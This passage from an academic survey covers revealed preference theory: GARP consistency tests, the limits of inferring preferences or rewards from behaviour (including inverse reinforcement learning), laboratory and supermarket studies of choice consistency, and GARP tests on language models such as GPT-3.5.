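Here n is the number of bits in each parameter, and the entries omit constant and logarithmic factors. A separable piecewise-linear function adds up the value of each good, and the value of an extra unit drops in steps as the agent gets more of that good. A CES function has the form (a₁x₁^ρ + … + a_dx_d^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ determines how easily one good can replace another. Under a Leontief function, the agent wants goods in fixed proportions, such as two parts of flour to one of butter.

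The rows differ because a single purchase reveals more about some agents than others. A Leontief agent's purchase directly shows the proportions in which it uses the goods. A CES agent with ρ below 1 that buys some of goods i and j without reaching a limit on either sets the ratio of their marginal utilities, (aᵢ/aⱼ) × (xᵢ/xⱼ)^(ρ−1), equal to their price ratio. Two such purchases at different price ratios give two equations for the two unknowns, aᵢ/aⱼ and ρ. A linear agent's purchase gives only inequalities, because it shows which goods provide at least as much utility per dollar as others but not the exact ratios of their weights.

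### What the observer can recover as data grow

Economists also want to know whether preferences can be recovered without assuming a formula for them. Malhotra, Kübler and Polemarchakis (2021) prove in *Exact inference from finite market data* that, under certain conditions, if an agent strictly prefers x to y, a finite number of purchases will reveal it. A finite number of purchases also determines demand at any given prices and income to within any margin the observer chooses.

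The proof is short when the agent chooses between pairs of bundles. If it prefers x to y and its preference is continuous, it also prefers some bundle x′ slightly smaller than x to some bundle y′ slightly larger than y. If the observer keeps offering pairs that come arbitrarily close to every possible pair, the agent will eventually face such a choice. When it takes x′ over y′, monotonicity implies that it prefers x to y.

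Finitely many observations are enough to identify any particular strict preference between two bundles, but no fixed number of observations is enough to decide every pair.

When the choices are purchases from budgets, the result also requires prices that come arbitrarily close to every possible price vector, and a preference that is strictly convex and Lipschitzian. Strict convexity means that the agent prefers a mixture of two different bundles to the worse of the two. The Lipschitz condition limits how much wider the gap between two nearby indifference curves can be at one point than at another. Malhotra and colleagues find it surprising that their theorem needs this condition, since it cannot be tested with a finite record of choices.

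Recovering a utility function is harder than recovering a preference. *Recovering Utility* (Chambers, Echenique and Lambert, 2023) gives an example in which the observer knows the preference perfectly at every stage and still ends up with the wrong utility. In a simple version of the problem, the agent prefers more money to less, and the observer represents this preference by the function 1 + x/n after n observations, where x is the amount of money. Each function represents the preference correctly, but as n grows the functions converge to the constant 1, which represents an agent that doesn't care how much money it gets.

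Chambers and colleagues avoid this by scaling utility so that the worst payoff always has utility 0 and the best has utility 1. They study bets whose money payoffs depend on which state of the world occurs. Money matters to the result because it lets the observer know in advance that a bet paying more in every state is at least as good.

They prove that, for a suitable sequence of experiments, any continuous and weakly monotone preferences that exactly reproduce the agent's choices converge to its true preference. The options in these experiments come arbitrarily close to every possible bet, and the observer eventually offers every pair of them. If the preferences also have the standard form, with the scale fixed as above, the utility functions converge too. For an agent that maximises expected utility, the observer therefore recovers both how likely it thinks each state is and how it values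 money.

Another of their theorems allows for mistakes. The agent faces random pairs of bundles and may choose the worse one, but the probability of choosing the better one always exceeds one half by some minimum margin. The observer picks the utility function that explains the most choices. If the utility functions meet certain regularity conditions, this estimate converges to the true utility.

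The guaranteed rate of convergence can be slow. In one case the theorem covers, the bound on the error shrinks in proportion to n^(−1/(2d)) for n choices over bundles of d goods. Halving the bound takes 16 times as many choices with two goods and 1,024 times as many with five. The theorem also doesn't give a method for finding a utility function that explains as many choices as possible, which is the same kind of problem as computing the Houtman–Maks index.

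### An agent that minimises its own utility

All of these results assume that the agent chooses what it prefers, at least more often than not. This assumption combines two kinds of preference that Rubinstein and Salant (2008) distinguish in *Some Thoughts on the Principle of Revealed Preference*. An agent's behavioural preference is the ranking that its choices maximise, and its mental preference is the ranking that reflects its well-being.

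In one thought experiment, a person has a clear idea of what makes them happy, and we could even measure their happiness, but they always act as if to minimise it. The cause might be a mental problem, or a rule of thumb unrelated to their desires. Suppose this person likes curry best, then pasta, then soup. They choose soup from all three dishes, and pasta when soup is not available. These choices pass the usual consistency test for menus, that removing a dish the person did not choose never changes the choice. But the preference that explains them ranks soup first, then pasta, then curry, which is the reverse of what the person enjoys.

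Tests on purchases assume that more is better, so they can detect some agents of this kind. Suppose an agent enjoys a unit of either good equally but always spends its whole income on the good that gives less enjoyment for the money. With an income of 4, it buys (2, 0) at prices (2, 1) and (0, 2) at prices (1, 2), which violates GARP.

Suppose that an agent buys two goods that both harm it, so that its true utility is −(x₁ + x₂). If the agent minimises this utility, it buys as many units as it can afford, just as a maximiser of x₁ + x₂ would. Its purchases satisfy GARP, and an observer would conclude that each one left it as well off as possible, although each did the most harm its budget allowed.

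Less extreme cases lead to the same kind of error. In another of Rubinstein and Salant's examples, a decision maker receives the files of candidates A and B in alphabetical order and picks the top file, ignoring what the files contain. An observer who does not know this might conclude that the decision maker prefers A.

Some preferences never show up in choices, even if the agent is fully rational. Suppose two players each choose action a or b. Both players most prefer that they both play a, then that they both play b, and least prefer that their actions differ. If one player plays a, the other reveals a preference for matching by also playing a, and likewise for b. But neither player alone can choose between both playing a and both playing b, so their choices don't reveal which of these outcomes they prefer.

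### Inverse reinforcement learning

Machine learning researchers met the same problem when they tried to infer goals from behaviour. In reinforcement learning, a system learns which actions earn the most reward over time. Each action taken in a state of the world leads to a new state with certain probabilities. A reward function scores each action in each state, and a policy specifies which action to take in each state. Inverse reinforcement learning infers the reward function behind an observed policy.

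In one of the first papers on the subject, published in 2000, Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell found that many reward functions fit any given policy. A constant reward is always one of them, because every policy is optimal if all actions earn the same. A constant utility function rationalises every data set for the same reason. Early methods selected the reward function under which the observed policy beats the alternatives by the largest margin. This rules out a constant reward, but it relies on a selection rule that the designer chooses rather than infers from the data.

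Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe two sources of this ambiguity that Amin and Singh had identified a year earlier. The first is harmless, because adding a constant to the reward or multiplying it by a positive number leaves the best policy unchanged. The second arises because a single environment offers too few contrasts. A commuter who always takes the coast road may like the view or may want to arrive quickly. Roadworks that made the coast road slower would help to separate the two explanations, much as price changes help when inferring preferences from purchases. Observing optimal behaviour in a rich enough class of environments removes the second source of ambiguity.

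That solution works only if the behaviour is optimal, so it does not help with people who make systematic mistakes.

### Separating what an agent wants from how it decides

Armstrong and Mindermann treat the way an agent decides as a second unknown. They call it the planner, a function that takes a reward function and returns a policy. The planner contains all of the agent's rationality and biases. If p is the planner and R is the reward function, the policy is p(R). The observer sees the policy and wants to split it into p and R.

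Any reward function fits any policy, even when the observer knows the policy perfectly and would learn nothing by watching the agent for longer. This is because the planner could ignore the reward and always return the observed policy.

Suppose someone eats biscuits in the evening whenever there are some in the cupboard, and stays at home when there are none. At least five explanations fit these choices.

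| What the person wants | How the person decides |
|---|---|
| Good health and, less strongly, the taste of biscuits | Sensibly, except when temptation is close at hand |
| Nothing | Follows this routine whatever the reward |
| To eat biscuits when there are some and stay in when there are none | Takes the action with the highest immediate reward |
| To do anything except that | Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward |
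| Bad health and, less strongly, to avoid the taste of biscuits | Does what the planner in the first row would do for someone with the opposite wants |

Most people would find the first row reasonable. Armstrong and Mindermann call the next three degenerate, because anyone who knows the policy can write them down without understanding the person. The last row reverses both the planner and the reward in the first. The reversed planner −p is defined by −p(R) = p(−R), so −p(−R) = p(R) and the policy is unchanged. The person who minimises their own happiness is an example of this reversal.

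The explanations lead to different advice. An observer who believes the first would help the person keep biscuits out of the house. One who believes the third would change nothing, because the person already earns the full reward every evening, and one who believes the last would keep the cupboard full. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a result that, for any policy the observer adopts on the person's behalf, some reward function makes the loss at least half the worst possible loss.

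Scientists often choose the simplest of several explanations that fit equally well, a principle known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann show that this principle does not single out the reasonable explanation of an agent's choices when simplicity is measured by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that describes an object.

1. Given any planner and reward function that fit, a computer can produce the policy by running one on the other. Describing the policy therefore takes at most slightly more code than describing the pair.
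2. Given the policy, a few more lines of code produce each degenerate pair. For example, the third row needs a reward of 1 for whatever action the policy takes and 0 for any other, plus an instruction to take the action with the highest reward.
3. The degenerate pairs are therefore at most slightly longer than the shortest pair that fits.
4. Reversing any pair takes only two minus signs, so the reversed pair is about as simple as the original.

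These steps depend on the programming language. In a contrived language, the reasonable pair could have the shortest description, but designing that language would require already knowing which pair was reasonable. The argument therefore assumes an ordinary language, in which simple operations take little code.

Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture, but do not prove, that the reasonable explanation is more complex than the degenerate ones. They support this with evidence that judgements about rationality contain a great deal of detail. A full account of a person's biases would have to include, for example, how much an irrelevant number changes what they will pay, and why the effect is larger for chocolate than for wine. People from different cultures explain the same behaviour differently, and the order of questions can change how people assess their own values.

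The reversal argument does not depend on the conjecture, because even if the reasonable explanation were as short as any other, its reversal would be about as short. In most programming languages, finding the largest number in a list takes no more code than finding the smallest, so simplicity gives little reason to think that an agent maximises its reward instead of minimising it.

### Assumptions that narrow the answer

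Revealed preference theory avoids this problem by fixing the planner. It assumes that the agent picks a best affordable bundle. The utility functions that fit the observed choices are then the candidates for its preferences. Armstrong and Mindermann consider this assumption a reasonable approximation in many cases, but note that people who fail to reach a goal need not have wanted to fail. Several weaker assumptions also narrow down what the agent's preferences could be.

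An observer can model errors explicitly, most commonly with noisy rationality, in which the probability of an action is proportional to the exponential of its value. If the person eats the biscuits on nine evenings out of ten, this model implies eating them is worth ln 9, or about 2.2 units, more than leaving them. It treats a habit the person regrets as a strong preference, because it assumes people make the worst mistakes least often. Chambers and colleagues' theorem on mistakes has a similar weakness, since it requires the agent to choose the better option from every pair more often than not.

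More specific models can identify more about an agent's values. Armstrong and Mindermann cite work by Evans and colleagues, who infer preferences together with particular biases, such as short-sighted planning. An observer who allows for this bias can treat a person's decision not to buy biscuits on Monday as evidence about what they want on Friday. Akgün and Gerasimou's 2026 method similarly searches for a ranking and a pattern of limited attention that together explain choices from menus.

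Rubinstein and Salant show how an observer who knows what kind of procedure a person uses to choose can infer its details from their choices. Suppose someone rejects any hotel that another available hotel beats on both stars and price, then picks their favourite from the rest. If they choose hotel C when only A and C are available, but A when B is added, B must have eliminated C. This inference, like those of Evans and of Akgün and Gerasimou, depends on the assumed procedure. If the person's actual procedure is not among the models the observer considers, the answer may be wrong even if it fits every observed choice.

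Varying the environment can also help an observer distinguish between explanations. An agent that always takes the highest immediate reward should not change its behaviour when only an action's later consequences change. So if the person stops eating biscuits after a doctor's warning, and the immediate reward for eating them has not changed, an observer can rule out the third explanation. Similarly, showing Rubinstein and Salant's decision maker the files in reverse order would reveal that a file's position decides the choice.

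However varied the environments, observations cannot rule out the reversed explanation, which pairs the planner −p with the reward −R, because −p(−R) equals p(R) in every environment. They also cannot rule out a planner that ignores the reward and has a fixed response to each environment. The observer still has to assume something about how the planner responds to rewards.

In Armstrong and Mindermann's framework, asking people what they want does not avoid the problem, because speech is another action the policy produces. A reversed explanation can account for what a person says as well as what they do. Using stated preferences therefore means assuming that people usually know what they want and report it honestly. This assumption is plausible for many everyday wants, but less so where the wording or order of the questions changes the answers.

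Partial identification reports only the conclusions that hold under every remaining explanation, rather than choosing one explanation. Varian's bounds are an example. Chen, Lanier and Quah (2024), in *Goodness-of-fit and utility estimation*, extend this approach to purchases that violate GARP. They show that, under most standard measures of fit, there often isn't a best-fitting utility function to use instead.

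In one example, an agent buys (4, 4) at prices (2, 1) and (2, 5) at prices (1, 2), spending 12 each time. On the first occasion (2, 5) would have cost 9, and on the second (4, 4) would have cost exactly 12, so the purchases violate GARP. If the first purchase had been (3.99, 4.02), it would still have cost 12, but it would have cost 12.03 on the second occasion, so there would have been no violation. The same is true of bundles even closer to (4, 4). For any error above zero, some utility function therefore fits the actual purchases to within that error, but none fits them exactly, so no utility function fits best.

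Chen and colleagues instead call one bundle robustly preferred to another if there is a utility function such that it, and every other that fits the observed choices at least as well, ranks the first bundle at least as high as the second. They apply this definition to US households' supermarket purchases to bound how much more of other drinks would compensate a household for buying 25 per cent less soda. The Afriat, Varian and Houtman–Maks measures of fit give broadly similar answers, and Varian's gives the tightest bounds.

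Their method assumes that the household's welfare is represented by a continuous utility function that rises with the amount of each good, and that the chosen measure of fit captures how far the household falls short of maximising that function. The survey test that He and Hu studied in 2026 drops the assumption that more is always better but still assumes that respondents choose the answers they like best.

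Without assumptions about the planner, every reward function remains possible, so partial identification gives no information about values. Yet people often judge what others want and when they are making mistakes, and these judgments often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions about which wants are likely and what counts as roughly rational behaviour, and that they cannot have learned them from observation alone.

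## Laboratory experiments and purchase records

Economists have given GARP tests to students, children, shoppers and a cross-section of the Dutch public. Many people violate the axiom, usually by small amounts. How much we can learn from a pass or a violation depends on the budgets, because with some sets of budgets almost any choices would pass.

### Giving money to a stranger

Andreoni and Miller (2002), in *Giving According to GARP*, treated generosity as a preference over two goods, money for oneself and money for a stranger. They asked 176 students from economics courses to divide tokens that were worth different amounts to the student and the stranger. In one task, each of 75 tokens was worth 20 cents to the student and 10 cents to the stranger, so the student could keep $15, give the stranger $7.50, or choose a split in between. Another task reversed the two values. Most students made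 eight such choices and 34 made eleven, and the experimenters paid out one choice picked at random.

Eighteen subjects violated GARP, but 14 of them still had an Afriat index of 1, because an arbitrarily small change in their choices would have removed the violation. Only three subjects scored below 0.95, the threshold that Andreoni and Miller took from Varian. The consistent subjects had very different preferences. Of all the subjects, 23 per cent always kept everything, 14 per cent always equalised the payoffs, and 6 per cent gave the tokens to whoever would earn more from them.

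The 34 subjects also faced choices designed to test whether more is always better. For example, a subject held 10 points, the stranger held 130, and the subject chose how much each point was worth, from 0 to 10 cents. Choosing 6 cents instead of 10 costs the subject 40 cents and the stranger $5.20. In these tasks, 23 per cent of subjects showed non-monotone preferences. Choices from the ordinary budgets could not have revealed this, because any data that pass GARP can be rationalised by monotone preferences.

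### How many random choosers would pass

Stephen Bronars proposed a benchmark for revealed preference tests in 1987. The analyst simulates people who pick a point at random on each budget line, with every point equally likely, and calculates the share who violate GARP. This share is the power of the test. If it is low, passing is weak evidence of rationality, because most random choosers would pass too.

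The test's power depends on how the budgets cross. In the two tasks with 75 tokens, the budget lines cross where each person gets $5. A subject's choices contradict each other only if they keep less than $5 when their own tokens are worth more and give less than $5 when the stranger's tokens are worth more. In the first task, a random chooser is equally likely to keep any amount from nothing to $15, so the chance of keeping less than $5 is one third. The chance of giving less than $5 in the second task is also one third, so the test detects only one random chooser in nine with these two budgets.

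With two goods, no more than a quarter of random choosers would violate GARP on any pair of budgets, because the two probabilities always add up to less than 1. No violation is possible when one budget contains the other, as in two of the tasks, which offered 60 and 100 tokens, each worth 10 cents to either person.

The test's power rises quickly as crossing budgets are added. Andreoni and Miller found that 78.1 per cent of simulated random choosers violated GARP with their eight budgets and 94.7 per cent with eleven. *The Emergence of Economic Rationality of GPT* (2023) reports a figure of 99.9 per cent with 25 randomly generated budgets.

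Demuynck and Hjertstrand describe a measure called predictive success, which subtracts the share of random choosers who would pass from the share of real people who do. In the sessions with eight budgets, 91 per cent of subjects and 22 per cent of random choosers passed, which gives a predictive success of 0.69. With eleven budgets, 85 per cent of subjects and 5 per cent of random choosers passed, which gives 0.80. The test with eleven budgets provides stronger evidence that people choose consistently, even though a larger share of subjects failed it.

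Bronars's benchmark can overstate power if real people never choose from the parts of the budget where contradictions arise. For example, a subject who always keeps every token cannot violate GARP in these tasks. Andreoni and Miller therefore ran a second simulation using only choices that real subjects had made from the same budgets. The shares of simulated subjects violating GARP fell to 76.4 and 85.7 per cent.

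### Children, students and economists

In *GARP for Kids*, Harbaugh, Krause and Berry (2001) tested children aged about 7 and 11 and undergraduates aged about 21. Each participant chose a bundle of potato chips and fruit juice from each of 11 lists of three to seven bundles, and received one of the bundles they had chosen. The lists required no arithmetic of the children, and their design prevented spurious violations of GARP that could have arisen from offering the goods only in whole units.

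| Group | Participants | With no violations | Choices involved in a violation, out of 11 | Mean Afriat index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second graders | 31 | 26% | 4.3 | 0.93 |
| Sixth graders | 42 | 62% | 2.1 | 0.96 |
| Undergraduates | 55 | 65% | 2.0 | 0.94 |
| Simulated, drawn from real choices | 10,000 | 2% | 8.3 | 0.75 |

Even the youngest children were much more consistent than the simulated choosers. Consistency improved between the ages of 7 and 11 but hardly improved after that, although Harbaugh and colleagues caution that a more demanding test might show a difference between 11-year-olds and adults. Among the 37 sixth graders whose mathematics scores were available, a score two standard deviations higher was associated with 25 per cent fewer violations, but the relationship was not statistically significant.

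Harbaugh and colleagues first tried to use economics graduate students and faculty as the adult comparison group. These participants worried more about the embarrassment of violating GARP than about getting the snacks they preferred. Most chose bundles with only one of the goods because they knew this would satisfy GARP, so their consistency revealed little about their taste in snacks.

Adults do worse in some experiments with more goods. Reinhard Sippel asked 42 students to choose among eight goods, including Coca-Cola and video games, at ten sets of prices. Harbaugh and colleagues report that 24 of the students (57 per cent) violated GARP, but Andreoni and Miller put the figure for the same study at 95 per cent. In Mattei's experiment with eight goods and 20 budgets, between 30 and 50 per cent of subjects had violations, compared with 99 per cent of random choosers.

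### Consistency and wealth in the Netherlands

In *Who Is (More) Rational?* (2014), Choi, Kariv, Müller and Silverman applied the test to the general population, recruiting 1,182 adults from a Dutch household panel. Each participant made 25 choices about how to divide money between two accounts, knowing that only one would pay out and that each was equally likely to. The two goods were therefore money in one event and money in the other, and the exchange rate between them varied from choice to choice.

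*How General Are Measures of Choice Consistency?* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a mean Afriat index of 0.881, compared with 0.937 in an earlier experiment of the same kind. More consistent participants also tended to be wealthier. A score one standard deviation higher was associated with 15 to 19 per cent more household wealth, even among people with similar incomes, education and families.

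Choi and colleagues wanted a measure of decision quality that did not depend on what people want. A household may have little wealth because it decides badly, prefers to spend now, or has faced constraints that an observer cannot see. In the experiment, everyone had the same information, and a person with any stable preferences could get a perfect score. The correlation between consistency and wealth does not establish that consistent choices make people rich, because managing wealth may also give people practice at this kind of decision.

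### Supermarket purchases

Echenique, Lee and Shum applied the test to purchases by 494 households at four grocery stores in a Midwestern US city from June 1991 to June 1993. They grouped food items by brand and added up each household's purchases for each of 26 four-week periods.

In the purchase records, 396 households, or 80 per cent, violated GARP. All but one of these made choices that directly contradicted each other in at least one pair of periods. The violations were small, with a typical money-pump cost of about 6 per cent of spending, or $12.80 on the average monthly food bill of $213. Smaller, older, poorer and less educated households had costlier violations.

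Some of these violations may come from errors in the data. Echenique, Lee and Shum used shelf prices, but 14 per cent of transactions took place at other prices, mainly because of coupons. The record shows a coupon only if the household used it. They tested whether price errors as large as the typical variation in coupon discounts could explain the money-pump costs, and found none too large to explain this way. But the test rarely rejects rationality, because it compares each cost with an upper limit on what errors could produce. It also assumes that an extra dollar is worth the same to a household in every period.

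As a random-choice benchmark, Echenique, Lee and Shum simulated households that divided their spending at random. Only three or four of the 494 violated GARP, so the random households looked far more rational than the real ones. The predictive success of utility maximisation in these data is about −0.8.

The large number of brands is a likely reason. A shopper who spreads money at random over many brands is hardly affected by any one price, so each basket costs about the same in every period. The shopper can then afford last month's basket only by spending about as much as last month or more, so cycles are rare. Real households buy only a few brands, so each price change affects them more. Echenique, Lee and Shum conclude that random behaviour is a poor stand-in for irrational behaviour, but they know of no accepted alternative, since there are many ways to be irrational.

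Small price changes also limit how low an index can go. Suppose that between two months some prices rise by up to 10 per cent and none fall. If the household's two baskets contradict each other, each month has a ratio of what the other month's basket would have cost to what the household spent. The product of the two ratios equals the factor by which the first basket's cost rose, divided by the same factor for the second. This is at least 1/1.1, so the ratios cannot both be below about 0.953. The Afriat index for two observations is the larger ratio, so no household could score below 0.95. Andreoni and Miller could vary the relative price of giving much more widely, from one quarter to four.

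### What the till does not record

Researchers who use purchase records must make decisions that experimenters can avoid, starting with how long each observation should last. In weekly data, a household that buys four packs of coffee in a sale and none for the next three weeks would seem to have lost its taste for coffee. Echenique, Lee and Shum used four-week totals to reduce this problem. However, longer periods leave fewer observations and average away short-lived price changes, which often make budgets cross.

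Combining products into categories creates a different error. Suppose mince costs 5 per kilogram and steak costs 15. A household buys two kilograms of mince in January and one kilogram of each in February. The average price it pays per kilogram of meat rises from 5 to 10, although neither product's price has changed. Crawford and Polisson (2016), in *Demand Analysis with Partially Observed Prices*, point out that such averages partly reflect the household's own tastes, whereas the theory requires prices that the household takes as given.

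Without such grouping, most prices are missing from purchase records. Crawford and Polisson describe a typical British shopper who bought 2,901 different products over 207 days, 60 per cent of them only once. The record contains a price only when the shopper bought the product, so 98.4 per cent of the daily prices are unknown. Analysts can fill in prices from other shoppers' purchases, but few people buy the same product in the same place on the same day. Analysts can also drop products. Echenique, Lee and Shum excluded brands without a price in every period, which removed 12.5 per cent of purchases.

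Crawford and Polisson propose testing whether any values for the missing prices would make the purchases consistent. The Afriat inequalities multiply each price by the observation's multiplier λ(t). When a price is missing, the analyst treats λ(t) times the price as a single unknown, which keeps the inequalities linear, so a linear program can solve them. The test covers goods that were out of stock as well as those the shopper rejected.

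This flexibility reduces the power of the test. If a household buys only coffee in January and only tea in February, the analyst can always suppose that tea was too expensive in January and coffee too expensive in February. The purchases then pass the test regardless of why the household made them. Violations can arise only when the baskets have enough products in common.

Whole-unit purchases cause fewer difficulties in purchase records than in some experiments, because shoppers can spend their change on other things. Polisson and Quah showed that GARP is still the right test in this case, provided that the household's ranking of the recorded goods does not depend on its other spending. Echenique, Lee and Shum make the same assumption about food, so a violation in their data could mean that the assumption is wrong rather than that the household is irrational.

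### Tastes that change

A household may also want different things at different times. Suppose it has 4 to spend each season and wants only soup in winter and only salad in summer. Whether its purchases violate GARP depends on the prices.

| Prices | Winter purchase | Summer purchase | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| The wanted good costs 2, the other 1 | 2 soups | 2 salads | Violation, with an Afriat index of 1/2 |
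| The wanted good costs 1, the other 2 | 4 soups | 4 salads | No violation |

Each basket would have cost only 2 in the other season in the first case, and 8 in the second. The household's tastes change just as much in both cases, and it faces the same two budget sets, but in the opposite order. Bronars's benchmark therefore gives both cases the same power, although the change is detectable in only one. *On the meaning of the Critical Cost Efficiency Index* (2021) makes a similar criticism of the benchmark, that random choices may show no difference between sets of prices that differ in how well they detect unstable preferences.

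Echenique, Lee and Shum found a lower average money-pump cost between summer and winter purchases (1.52 per cent) than between winter and spring purchases (2.16 per cent). They had expected summer purchases to conflict with winter ones, because demand for ice cream peaks in summer. They note that shops tend to lower grocery prices when demand is high, which may explain the result. If ice cream is cheaper in summer, buying more of it then looks like an ordinary response to price.

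### The same people in the laboratory and the shop

Researchers can control budgets in an experiment, but the stakes are small and the tasks are unfamiliar. Purchase records show what people do with their own money, but the researcher has to reconstruct the budgets. Chen, Liu and colleagues compared both kinds of evidence for the same 1,055 regular customers of a supermarket chain in southern China. The experiment was similar to the Dutch one, with 11 possible allocations in each choice. Payments averaged 57 yuan, or about $9, while participants spent an average of 482 yuan a month on meat and vegetables.

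| | Experiment | Supermarket |
|---|---|---|
| Observations per person | 22 choices | 24 months |
| Goods | Money in two accounts | Meat and vegetables |
| People with no violations | 28.2% | 15.5% |
| Mean Afriat index | 0.941 | 0.946 |
| Random choosers' scores above 0.9 | 1.5% | 6.2% |

Purchase records do not always have low power. Random choosers rarely got high scores when the records had only two categories and a separate price series for each customer.

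Average scores were nearly identical in the two settings, but the correlation between a person's two scores was close to zero on each of the Afriat, Houtman–Maks, money pump and minimum cost indices. Chen, Liu and colleagues then gave 302 other customers three laboratory tasks, which involved risk, giving and food. The correlations between scores were 0.41 for risk and giving, 0.31 for risk and food, and 0.25 for giving and food. The food task offered ham and tomatoes at realistic prices, so these results suggest that the setting matters as well as the type of good.

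Supermarket scores were also unstable over time. Customers' scores from two years of purchases correlated at only 0.11 to 0.19 with their scores from two other years. A measure this unstable cannot correlate strongly with anything else, so noise may partly explain the weak correlation between supermarket and laboratory scores. When Chen, Liu and colleagues made more restrictive assumptions about preferences, the correlations within the supermarket data rose, but the correlation with the experiment stayed near zero.

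They also compared each person's record with shuffled versions of it, which keep the person's budgets but randomly reassign the shares of spending among those budgets. If fewer than 5 per cent of the shuffled records score higher than the real one, the person counts as an approximate utility maximiser. By this standard, 77 per cent of participants were approximate maximisers in the experiment but only 23 per cent were in the supermarket. Those who met the standard in the experiment were no more likely than the others to meet it in the supermarket.

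These results make it risky to treat a person's score as a general measure of how well they make decisions. Customers who shopped more often were more consistent in the supermarket, which suggests that experience with a particular kind of choice helps. Family income and education did not significantly predict the Afriat index in either setting. Chen, Liu and colleagues measured income, not wealth, so the Dutch link between consistency and wealth may still hold, but it concerns consistency in one laboratory task.

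### Using the scores to choose a utility model

An analyst might also use these scores to decide which utility function best describes a person. Chen, Lanier and Quah prove that no index can be both accurate and continuous, two properties such an analyst would want. An accurate index gives a perfect score only to data that pass GARP, and a continuous index never changes abruptly when the data change slightly. The Afriat and Varian indices are continuous but not accurate, and the Houtman–Maks index is accurate but not continuous.

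The kind of index used affects real results. In the giving experiment, 14 subjects violated GARP but had an Afriat index of 1, so their data lie on the boundary between consistent and inconsistent. A subject who made eight choices, with only one pair in conflict, would have a Houtman–Maks index of 7/8. Andreoni and Miller's finding that over 98 per cent of subjects were consistent relies on the Afriat index, as only 90 per cent passed GARP itself. Chen, Lanier and Quah see no principled way to decide which kind of index is better.

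For some narrower classes of utility function, such as homothetic functions, the conflict disappears, and an analyst can find a best-fitting function in the class. But the analyst cannot choose between classes by comparing their scores, because every homothetic function is also a utility function, so the general model always scores at least as well as the homothetic one. A fair comparison has to allow for how easily each model fits random choices, which again requires choosing a benchmark.

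Choices may also fit a utility function well because people follow a rule of thumb. Chen, Liu and colleagues found that 26 per cent of participants chose options near the middle of the list when the two prices were similar. Of those who did this in the risk task, 45 per cent also did it in the giving task, compared with 20 per cent of the others. A utility function that places weight on balance would fit both sets of choices, and an analyst might infer that these people dislike both risk and inequality. But if they were only picking the middle of a list, that function might not predict what they would do with the same money without a list.

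## Tests on language models

An experimenter can ask a language model budget questions hundreds of times and change the wording while keeping the budgets fixed. Models often choose very consistently under one wording and much less consistently under another.

### Putting budgets into a prompt

In *The Emergence of Economic Rationality of GPT* (2023), Yiting Chen and three co-authors tested GPT-3.5-Turbo, the model that then powered ChatGPT. They told it to act as a human decision maker and pick the solutions it liked most. Each run had 25 questions, each giving it 100 points to spend on two goods at randomly generated rates, written in the form "1 point = 3 units of A". The researchers converted the rates to prices, recorded the bundle the model bought each time, and calculated one Afriat index for the 25 choices.

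The experiment had 100 runs for each of four pairs of goods, with 25 choices per run, or 10,000 choices in total. The pairs were money in two possible events, money today and in a month, money for oneself and for a stranger, and meat and tomatoes. For comparison, 347 people from a representative US sample answered the same kinds of question.

The model passed GARP in 95, 89, 81 and 92 of the 100 runs, respectively. Its mean index was at least 0.997 for every pair, while people averaged between 0.963 and 0.985. Because the runs are repeated measurements of one model, they show how reliably GPT-3.5 chose this way but don't establish how language models in general choose.

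Raising the model's temperature, which controls how random its answers are, from 0 to 1 left the scores about the same, although 9.8 per cent of the responses no longer contained a usable answer.

A model can satisfy GARP without responding to prices, for example by spending every point on good A. The researchers therefore checked whether GPT-3.5 bought relatively less of a good when its relative price rose. They used the rank correlation between relative quantities and relative prices, which is −1 when relative quantity always falls as relative price rises. The mean correlation was between −0.95 and −0.99 for GPT-3.5 and between −0.67 and −0.83 for people.

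The utility functions fitted to the model's choices were almost the same for all four pairs of goods, each close to √x₁ + √x₂. An agent with this utility function divides its points in proportion to the exchange rates. If a point buys three units of A or one unit of B, the agent spends 75 points on A and 25 on B. GPT-3.5 may therefore have applied one arithmetic rule to the numbers in the prompt, whether they referred to tomatoes or to a stranger's income. The study did not test this explanation, but the functions fitted to people's choices differed much more between pairs of goods.

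### The same budgets in different words

The researchers then changed how they presented the budgets. In one version, they stated prices as "2 points = 1 unit" instead of the equivalent "1 point = 0.5 units". In another, the model picked one of 11 bundles from the budget line instead of choosing its own division. The table gives the mean Afriat index for each version.

| Goods | Original wording | Prices per unit | List of 11 bundles |
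|---|---|---|---|
| Money in two events | 0.998 | 0.901 | 0.843 |
| Money today and in a month | 0.997 | 0.884 | 0.908 |
| Money for oneself and a stranger | 0.997 | 0.698 | 0.871 |
| Meat and tomatoes | 0.999 | 0.894 | 0.780 |

When the goods were money for oneself and money for a stranger, 88 per cent of runs with prices per unit scored below 0.9. People's scores also fell in the risk and time tasks, but by less. The researchers suggest that GPT-3.5 relied on common phrases when a format was unfamiliar. "50-50 split" might lead it to choose the midpoint of a budget, and "all or nothing" might lead it to choose the first or last bundle on a list.

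Telling the model to choose as a man or a woman, a young child or an elderly person, or someone with more or less education made no significant difference to its scores. Professional roles may matter more. Isaiah Andrews reports in *Revealed Rationality* that Wen (2025) found substantially lower GARP compliance when prompts assigned specialist roles such as economist or biotechnology expert. Andrews recommends keeping the role fixed within each set of questions, because the test assumes that one decision maker makes all the choices.

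Avner Seror's *The Moral Mind(s) of Large Language Models* (2024) extended GARP tests to moral choices. According to Andrews, it found that models differed in their choices.

A model can score perfectly in each of two formats and still choose inconsistently across them. Suppose a model with 100 points always spends them all on good A when prices are stated as units per point, and all on good B when they are stated as points per unit. Its choices are consistent within each format. But at prices (2, 1) in the first format it buys (50, 0), and at prices (1, 2) in the second it buys (0, 50). Each time, the other bundle would have cost only 50 points. The combined record therefore violates GARP and has an Afriat index of 1/2, which scoring the formats separately would not reveal.

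### Choosing between two portfolios

*The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (Buchanan and Foster, 2026) tested twelve models available in June 2026. Seven, from Google, Meta, Mistral AI and Alibaba, were open-weight models, whose developers publish the numbers that determine their output. The other five were GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Claude 4.5 Haiku, Claude 4.6 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite.

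Each question offered two investment portfolios, described by their expected return and standard deviation, which measures how much the return varies. The model had to answer A or B without reasoning first. These questions do not involve budgets, so they test conditions on choice that are related to GARP, rather than GARP itself.

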